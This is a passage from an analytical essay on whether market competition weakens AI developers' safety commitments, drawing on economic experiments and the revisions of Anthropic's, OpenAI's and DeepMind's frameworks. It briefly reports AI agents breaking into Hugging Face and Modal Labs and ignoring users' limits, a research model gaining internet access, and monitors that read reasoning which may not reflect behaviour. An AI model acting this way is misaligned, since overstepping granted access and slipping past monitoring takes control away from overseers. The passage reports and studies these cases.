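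The paper's summary makes the pattern look stronger and more uniform than it was. Its best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain raised deception by 5.7 percent.

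The experiment had no condition without competition, and the competing pitches in training came from the same model. A monopolist that tested its advertisements on customers could get the same result. El and Zou therefore show that rewarding a model for pleasing an audience can select for deception, but they do not show that deception increases with the number of rival developers. Competition would make the problem worse if it pushed developers to train harder for approval or to check less carefully what that training had changed.

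### When the excuse is true for an AI developer

The excuse "if I don't, someone else will" is true only if a rival supplies the same dangerous capability, and soon enough that the delay makes no difference. OpenAI made a deal with the US Defense Department hours after the department broke with Anthropic, but the deal alone doesn't show that the department obtained what Anthropic had refused to provide.

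The argument also requires that the rival's product replace the developer's own. In FULL, the market had room for only 15 trades, so one person's trade took the place of another's. AI developers, however, can all release models at once. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and a rival's has a 5 percent chance. If both release and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 6.9 percent. If the careful developer holds back and the rival still releases, that chance falls to 5 percent.

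The argument is stronger for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model, so a second model with the same weaknesses adds little danger. The argument therefore works better for a follower than for a leader, because the first developer to release a new capability decides when the danger begins. Some developers' safety policies allow them to relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it.

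A few months' delay can be valuable if somebody uses the time. Suppose a new model can find security flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access need six months to fix them, working at a steady pace. If a rival releases an equivalent model after four months, defenders will have fixed two-thirds of the flaws. If the rival needs only a week, they will have fixed about 4 percent. Even a long delay may achieve nothing if the developer waits without giving anyone access or improving its own safeguards.

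People sometimes argue that refusing to take part would make things worse. Falk and colleagues cite Boris Johnson, who told the British Parliament in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, less scrupulous countries would take its place. An AI developer can make the same argument about a careless rival. This is a good reason to compete if customers would otherwise use the rival's model and the developer stays more careful while competing, but a poor one if the developer's release also causes the rival to hurry.

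Even when replacement is likely, it may not justify going ahead. Suppose a delay would cost a developer 50 million dollars and prevent 1 billion dollars of harm to outsiders, but only if no rival fills the gap. A developer that cares about outsiders' losses as much as its own should wait if the chance that no rival steps in is above 5 percent, so it should delay even if it is 90 percent sure that one will. A developer that gives those losses a tenth as much weight should wait only if the chance of no rival stepping in is above 50 percent.

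## What customers reward: product-market experiments and industry studies of misconduct

A developer that can make a safer product, like the firms in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, still needs customers who want one. Competition gives customers more power to get what they want, as long as they can tell whether they are getting it. It should therefore raise standards where careless conduct harms customers and they can recognize it, and lower standards where careless conduct benefits them. If customers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, they choose on something else, such as price, and the careful firms gain nothing from their care.

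### Buyers who can pay to spare a stranger

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) describes a laboratory market in Zurich where firms could sell a dirty product or a clean one. Both were worth 50 points to a buyer. The dirty product cost nothing to make, but each sale took 60 points (15 Swiss francs) from a third person who had no say in the trade. The clean product cost the firm 10 points to make and harmed nobody. Traders in the mouse experiment had no harmless option, because every trade killed a mouse.

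In each round, six firms each posted one product and a price, and five buyers then took turns choosing from the products still available. The same people traded for 24 rounds but could not recognize one another between rounds, so no firm could build a reputation. If everyone were selfish, they would trade only dirty products, at a price of zero.

44 percent of purchases were clean, and this share stayed fairly steady after the first few rounds. Clean products sold for 2.7 points more than dirty ones in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six. By the end, buyers and sellers were splitting the 10-point cost of avoiding harm about equally.

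The researchers then varied the number of sellers and how easily buyers could learn which products were clean.

| Condition | Firms | Clean share of purchases | How often buyers learned the products' effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 44% | Always |
| More sellers | 8 | 54% | Always |
| Information on request, free | 6 | about 40% | 73% |
| Information on request, for 1 point | 6 | about 40% | 42% |

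Adding sellers lowered prices, and the share of clean products rose from 44 to 54 percent. That rise could be chance, and with only six or seven markets in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate fall. The price gap between clean and dirty products widened slightly. When rivals push prices down towards cost, a seller has little profit left to spend on clean production, so buyers have to cover more of the extra cost. Bartling and Weber suggest that buyers were willing to do so because the lower prices left them better off.

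Charging for information made buyers much less likely to look, but it did not reduce the clean share further. Most of those who stopped looking would probably have bought the dirty product anyway. In this market, though, buyers could learn the truth about every product with a single click, and buyers in real markets rarely have anything as reliable.

Bartling and Weber also gave another group the same choices the baseline buyers had faced, 24 times in a row, but without mentioning buying or selling. This group chose the harmless option only slightly more often than the buyers did. Repetition explains much of the mouse result, but it cannot explain this gap, because both groups made the same number of decisions.

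Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) added a second study to the published version of their paper, comparing Switzerland with China. Dirty products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others when deciding outside a market. How much people care about strangers in private therefore doesn't determine what their markets will supply. In both studies, buyers in markets showed less concern for others than people making comparable choices alone.

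The design favored good conduct in one respect, because each purchase determined what happened to one particular person, so no buyer could argue that someone else would do the harm anyway. In the vaccine experiment, people who could make that argument traded almost every unit.

### Richer buyers

Shleifer expected competition to improve ethics in the long run by making societies richer, because he thought richer people would pay more for ethical conduct. In *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber tested whether they do. Firms in their experiment chose among eleven grades of product. The dirtiest cost 20 points to make and took 60 points in total from six third parties, while the cleanest cost 30 points and did no harm. The researchers raised some buyers' incomes for the last twenty of the thirty rounds.

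Richer buyers chose less harmful products. The effect was modest when incomes rose moderately, and became large and statistically clear only when incomes rose about as much as China's income per person did between 2006 and 2017. Firms kept part of the extra money by charging higher markups on cleaner products. It made no difference whether other buyers had also become richer.

An earlier experiment by Friedrichsen (2017) suggested the opposite. Rich buyers favored the socially responsible firm in 10.2 percent of their choices, and poor buyers did so in 17.7 percent. But the experiment had only 37 buyers. Also, the workers who benefited from responsible purchases already earned slightly more than the firms, so a buyer who cared about equality had a reason to choose the other firm.

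Shleifer's optimism therefore has some experimental support, but it may take a decade of very fast growth to produce a clear change.

### Customers who want a lenient inspector

The Zurich buyers gained only a slightly lower price from harming someone. Sometimes, though, customers want to buy the misconduct itself. In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions on the government's behalf. The car's owner pays for the test and wants the car to pass, while other people breathe most of the pollution.

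The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. An owner whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the following year, and a regular customer can bring in repair work worth thousands of dollars a year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. With no direct record of cheating, they looked for garages that passed more cars than expected, given each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the area. Because a pass rate does not depend on anyone catching the garage, this method avoids a common problem in misconduct research, which is that recorded violations can be more frequent in one place simply because inspectors look harder there. But the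 researchers have to rule out innocent reasons for a high pass rate.

About 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, enough for about one in 80 failing cars to pass instead. The first nearby rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising with each added rival until about the sixth.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional nearby garage (percentage points) |
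|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established garages | +0.073 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.293 |
| Garages that test only their own organization's vehicles | about −0.8 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence that garages were cheating. A car's computer stores fault codes, which a mechanic can erase just before a test. Erasing them also resets several indicators, showing that the computer has not had time to recheck for faults. The rules let cars from model year 2000 or earlier take the test with two indicators unset, but allow newer cars only one. Older cars are therefore easier to pass by erasing codes, and nearby rivals raised the pass rate only for older cars.

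This pattern is harder to explain by better service or better-maintained cars in busy districts. But the comparison covers all cars on each side of the cutoff, not only those built close to it. Older cars also fail more often, so anything that helps cars pass can raise their pass rate more.

The comparison with garages that have no outside customers is an imperfect test of whether competition causes leniency. The 442 *fleet garages* belong to organizations such as police departments and universities. If competition causes leniency, these garages should not become more lenient when they have more neighbors, and Bennett and colleagues point out that they did not. But their pass rates were markedly lower in places with more garages, so something other than competition must vary with the number of garages, at least for fleet vehicles.

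Even so, several results fit the idea that garages respond to the threat of losing customers. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and nearby rivals had no detectable effect on whether their cars passed. Results were also similar when the local market was defined differently or distance was measured by driving time.

New garages need customers badly, and 40 percent of them closed within a year. Bennett and colleagues conclude that these entrants lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only in crowded areas. With no rival nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established garage's. New garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and about 6 percent of the garages in the study had that many.

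Competition also seems to have reduced the number of strict garages more than it increased the number of very lenient ones. Among garages that never had a nearby rival, 10.9 percent were in the strictest tenth of all garages, compared with 9.1 percent of garages that had one at some point. The difference at the lenient end was small enough to be due to chance. An industry's average standard can therefore fall without any increase in the most flagrant misconduct.

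The effect of one more rival is small compared with the fraud that earlier studies found. Studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors using an older tailpipe test fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Competition adds to a conflict of interest that already exists when the person being inspected chooses the inspector.

Bennett and colleagues describe research by Snyder (2010), which found that American liver-transplant centers also competed for patients by exaggerating how sick their patients were. Doctors admitted people to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. As other centers did the same, the advantage disappeared, and livers went to roughly the same patients as they would have if every center had been honest.

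### Credit ratings and the value of a reputation

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings but usually get them free, while the borrower pays for its rating and wants a high one. Unlike a garage, the agency also needs investors to trust it, because a borrower gains nothing from a rating that investors don't believe.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the ratings issued by the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, as a third, Fitch, challenged them. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and road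 transport and pipelines. The researchers used these differences to measure competition.

The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points) was associated with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, this fell to about one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

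The ratings became less informative as well as higher, so investors could not limit the damage simply by adjusting for the increase. Ratings explained less of the variation in the interest rates that investors demanded, and they predicted defaults less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

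Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had expanded in industries where ratings were going to rise or become unreliable anyway. They found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Financial accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large market share, so those industries do not seem to have been harder to judge. To check whether Fitch's growth caused the changes in ratings, they also predicted its later share from its position in 1995, which later events could not have influenced.

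These checks have not settled the matter. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that the rise in ratings depends on which industry characteristics the analysis accounts for. Becker and Milbourn also acknowledge that Fitch's share of ratings is an imperfect measure of competition. They would have preferred to use its share of revenue, but the agencies did not publish enough price data.

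Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An honest agency gives up some business today in return for the profits it can earn later if investors still trust it. When competition reduces those later profits, honesty becomes less worthwhile.

Suppose an agency earns 10 million dollars a year while investors trust it, and values a dollar 10 percent less for each year it has to wait for it. Inflating its ratings would bring in an extra 60 million dollars once, but the agency would earn nothing after investors found out. If they found out after one year, it would lose future profits worth 90 million dollars, so it would do better to stay honest. If competition halved its annual profit but left the gain from inflating the same, the loss would be 45 million dollars, and inflating the ratings would pay. Inflating would also pay at the original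 profit if investors took five years to find out, because the loss would then be only 59 million dollars.

Inaccurate ratings can take especially long to discover because agencies rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before repayment is due. Stock analysts, by contrast, make short-term forecasts, and the institutional investors who use them pay for them indirectly. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition among stock analysts had positive effects. They also cite Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008), who found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market.

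Customers who lose trust in a sole supplier have nowhere else to go, so some competition can make a reputation more valuable. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best when competition is modest. For AI, this suggests that two or three rivals might discipline a developer whose customers can detect carelessness, while many rivals with thin profits might not.

*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines credit ratings of governments, a market in which a smaller agency, DBRS, appears to have used fairly lenient ratings to establish itself. Pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings for market share. A similar temptation could arise in AI if developers chose and paid the evaluators who certify their models.

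### Savings that customers never see

A firm that cheats on its taxes can use the money to cut prices or to invest. Its customers may benefit a little, but they have no way of knowing why, and the public loses the tax revenue. This is close to what Shleifer describes, since the misconduct lowers the firm's costs.

In *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, Cai, Liu and Xiao studied more than 20,000 large and medium-sized industrial firms in China from 1995 to 2002. In their model, a firm hides profit from the tax authorities so that it has more money to invest. The stronger the competition, the more the firm loses by investing less than its rivals, so it hides more profit. It cheats to avoid falling behind, unlike Shleifer's owner, who becomes less ethical because of falling income.

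Because a firm's true profit can't be observed directly, the researchers estimated it by subtracting the cost of materials and other inputs from the value of the firm's output, then examined how closely reported profits followed the estimate. A firm in an industry one standard deviation more competitive than average reported up to 18 percent less profit than an otherwise identical firm in an average industry. Firms with higher tax rates or less access to credit also hid more profit.

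This method is reliable only if honest accounting differences between the two measures of profit do not vary with competition. If firms in competitive industries have more legitimate costs that the estimate leaves out, they will look dishonest when they are not. Cai and Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, used changes in government policy and other methods to deal with measurement errors and reverse causation. They again found more tax avoidance in more competitive environments.

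Studies of tax avoidance disagree about whether competition increases or reduces it. In *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance* (2020), a one-standard-deviation increase in import competition reduced firms' effective tax rates by 9 percent. *The relation between product market competition and corporate tax avoidance* reports that firms in Korea avoided less tax when they faced more competition. This link was stronger in firms with more independent boards, and the paper argues that competition disciplines managers.

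The effect could also change direction as competition grows. In *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) argue that competition gives managers more reason to avoid tax but makes the savings less valuable to shareholders. In their data, avoidance rises with competition and then falls, and the turning point depends on how productive and well governed a firm is. The Chinese and Korean firms might be on different sides of a turning point, but the two countries also differ in many other ways, including tax enforcement.

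Some tax avoidance is legal, so not all of it is misconduct. The studies are still relevant to AI developers, who can also save money in ways customers do not notice, such as by shortening an internal test. They suggest that competition often encourages such savings, though the effect can depend on a firm's board.

Carmakers have hidden harm from the authorities as well as from customers. Volkswagen installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used cars' actual emissions instead of laboratory results. Like the pass rates in New York, actual emissions can show cheating that the authorities have not caught. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose, and found more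 cheating where competition was fiercer.

### When customers bear the harm

Competition looks better when poor quality hurts the customer. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the effect of competition under fixed prices depends on which kind of supplier customers prefer. Hospitals in England have worked under fixed prices, like the New York garages, but patients want a hospital that will keep them alive, whereas car owners want a lenient garage.

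*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied a 2006 reform that encouraged English hospitals to compete for patients. The government set the price of each treatment, and patients could choose where to go for planned care. The study compared hospitals with many potential rivals and hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Where competition was more feasible, fewer patients died, hospital stays were shorter, and treatment cost no more.

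In the 1990s, English hospitals negotiated prices with the health authorities and family doctors who bought care for patients. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Buyers could easily see how long patients waited but had little information about how many died. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits while letting less visible aspects of care get worse.

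Both the pricing rules and the available information changed between the two periods, so we cannot tell from the comparison which mattered more. Heart attacks are an odd test of patient choice, because an ambulance crew normally decides where the patient goes. The usual defense is that survival after a heart attack reflects how well a hospital is run in general. But if hospitals in cities, where rivals are close together, were already improving faster for another reason, we could mistakenly credit the 2006 reform.

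Airline passengers also suffer when their supplier is careless, but they can't inspect maintenance. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that less profitable American airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among smaller carriers. This suggests that financial pressure can reduce safety even when customers care a great deal about it. It does not show that competition was responsible, since poor management can both lower profits and cause accidents. Accident rates also continued to fall after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and competition increased.

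Airlines and their crews lose a great deal in a crash, and outside investigators usually find the cause. Hospitals in the 1990s could let death rates rise with less risk of anyone noticing. For customers to reward safety, they or someone acting for them must therefore be able to connect the harm they suffer to the supplier.

### What AI customers can notice

People who buy AI products gain from some kinds of carelessness by developers and suffer from others. They most easily notice unreliability, including faults like those that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition should encourage developers to fix such problems, as it seems to have encouraged English hospitals to improve after 2006.

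Customers also suffer when a supplier leaks their data, but they can't easily judge the risk before they sign a contract. They may learn of a leak months later or never find out which supplier was responsible. Security therefore resembles the quality of a bond rating, which can decline for years before anyone suffers the consequences. A developer whose rivals attract customers through price and speed may cut back on protection that customers can't see.

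Most of the harm from catastrophic misuse falls on people other than the customer, and some customers prefer the more lenient supplier. Users are inconvenienced as soon as a model refuses their request, and they know it, just as drivers know when their car has failed its test. The benefit of refusing, such as a prevented attack, goes to strangers and may be impossible to observe. Developers therefore learn quickly that a safeguard annoys customers, but much more slowly, if at all, that it has prevented harm.

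Passing a polluting car in an emissions test harms others, but many requests that a cautious AI model refuses are harmless, so leniency by an AI developer is not always misconduct. A developer that responds to complaints by allowing more medical questions, for instance, may be correcting a mistake. Competition puts pressure on developers to loosen useful and useless safeguards alike, and they can't tell from a customer's complaint which kind it concerns.

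Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how differently AI customers can respond to a developer's standards. The department behaved like a car owner looking for a more accommodating garage, while the people who downloaded Claude in the following days were perhaps more like the Zurich buyers who paid extra for clean products. But downloading an app takes little effort, and we can't tell from a few days of high rankings how many people stayed or would have paid more.

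Neither reaction shows how most business customers choose. A company that says it chooses AI suppliers on safety may mean that it wants to keep its data private and avoid embarrassing mistakes in front of its own customers. Tsoy's model is also about safety in this sense. Researchers could find out whether businesses would also pay to protect outsiders by offering businesses two otherwise identical products, only one of which had passed a costly test for dangerous abilities, and varying the price difference.

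Even if many customers were willing to pay for safety, they might not prevent the worst harms. In the Zurich experiment, every clean purchase spared one person, so a clean share of 44 percent prevented 44 percent of the possible harm. But a catastrophe may require only one careless developer. If each of five developers independently had a 44 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be less than 2 percent.

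Customers' self-interest protects outsiders best when the same fault harms both. An agent that ignores its user's limits may also ignore other people's, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Training agents to respect instructions can therefore please customers and protect outsiders. But ordinary customers wouldn't notice any improvement from testing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, so a developer needs some other reason to pay for that test.

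## How AI developers' safety commitments have fared

A published promise can give a developer a reason to run tests that its customers would never notice, because staff, journalists and regulators can compare the company's actions with the promise. Since 2024, several leading developers have loosened their promises to pause, and some have cited competitors as a reason. But in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models, and the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some of a model's performance to make it less useful to attackers.

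### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security measures and limits on use. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models were advancing faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

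Anthropic anticipated the excuse that a rival's model was just as dangerous. A footnote allowed it to relax a model's safeguards if society's defenses improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not if other companies' language models had made that information available. Competitors' actions could justify looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

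Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024 and kept the wider wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. Under that policy, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this an escape clause and point out that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

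Apart from that clause, the 2025 rule on pausing was specific. If a model needed stricter security than Anthropic had, the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability until that security was in place.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. An appendix lists what it promises in relation to competitors. The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

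| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
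| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles how the leader behaves in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where it can be as careful as its lead allows. But Anthropic does not promise to delay if it has close rivals and at least one of them is careless. The model predicts the strongest pressure to cut precautions in that situation.

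The second promise is also hard to trigger. Suppose four competitors have such models, and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of finding strong evidence that any given one is careful. If these chances are independent, Anthropic has only a 24 percent chance of finding such evidence for all four.

Anthropic softened the change slightly in April 2026 by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. That sentence remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July. The company described the addition as mostly a clarification, and it falls well short of a promise to pause. Two of Anthropic's three promises about competitors depend on its definition of "highly capable". The company revised that definition in both April and July, and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to make precise.

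Press accounts oversimplified the rewrite. Semafor reported that under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped training an AI past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The old policy required particular safeguards, not certainty, and it allowed temporary substitutes and contained the escape clause. The new policy still contains some promises to delay.

In Williams and Freund's more accurate description, Anthropic's default used to be a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. The default is now a lower level, which Anthropic will raise only if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

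### Why Anthropic says it changed

Anthropic justifies the policy mainly as a response to a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Yet Anthropic also wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it was preparing for competition it expected.

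Anthropic (2026) gives three more reasons in its announcement of the new policy. The first is that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

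Anthropic also blames a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety rules, and requirements that a company might be unable to meet on its own. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They were critical of the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, because they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because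 breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny, while reporting a high risk may bring much less.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old promises were never as firm as they seemed, because Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. His account fits the policy's wording from October 2024 onwards better than the 2023 text, which made a narrow exception for emergencies and included a footnote rejecting competitors' models as an excuse.

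### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

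When OpenAI published that version in April 2025, it added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards at a more protective level.

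This clause is narrower than the one Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a system, while Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on course to build one. OpenAI's last condition should also stop it from lowering its safeguards all the way to the level of its least careful rival. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because several companies can each meet it and still increase the risk substantially between them. If five developers each added one percentage point to the annual chance of a disaster by relaxing a safeguard, each might call its own contribution small, but the total would be about five points.

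Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Critics also objected that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation, though that change had no stated connection to rivals' actions.

Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list steps it would take before relaxing them. All three companies had a clause about competitors by April 2025, within seven months of Anthropic widening its own.

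### What outside groups have found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, judging companies against fixed standards rather than each other. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

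Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. All three did worst on their plans for preventing AI from threatening human survival, where none scored above a D+. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, but the drop is weak evidence that the company became less careful, because its average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for another C+. Anthropic's 2.66 was also close to the 2.7 needed for a B−. If four experts graded an area, one of them raising a single grade by a full letter would add about 0.04 to a company's overall average, enough to give either company the higher grade.

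The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as models approach dangerous limits, and that some now make pausing depend on competitors. This finding matters more for our question than the grades do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

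The same companies also published longer, more detailed frameworks, so a framework can cover more risks while committing its developer to less. Google DeepMind's, for example, now covers manipulation by AI, AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and the company's internal use of new models.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and that its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture. It also campaigns for stricter rules, which affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company that works carefully can therefore lose credit because it opposes such a ban.

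Few companies have publicly engaged with the Index. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered the previous edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities". xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies." Six other companies did not immediately respond.

In March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also campaigns for stricter rules, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the Biden White House. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would make this clearer on the site. Nobody showed that the removal had changed the company's practices.

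The Midas Project made a more serious allegation in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against such a model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this model could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on how one reads that wording.

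### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI's two pauses came after the Index stopped collecting evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said it was slowing down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It also put its largest training run on hold. The monitoring system it introduced adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a 50-day training run would take about 60 days with the same computing power. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

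Fortune (2026) reported that under the new procedures, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If they cannot confirm that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or test. The system relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this text does not always reflect what drives the model's behavior. OpenAI said it was aware of the problem and had designed its training to reduce it.

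The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, was broader. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

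During this pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It said it was still working towards a full *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation.

The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, although they stopped different work. OpenAI accepted the first pause while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI could evidently pause for two weeks despite competition. But neither pause tested whether it would hold back for six months, or long enough for a rival to take its customers.

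When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That is still far above the previous model's 33 percent, and Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

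Filtering the training data is an especially relevant precaution for Moonshot because others can download its models. Users can often retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but adding knowledge that was filtered out of its training data is harder. The missing knowledge may also have driven away some customers, since companies that test their own defenses want a model that is good at finding security weaknesses.

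### Weaker wording and weaker conduct

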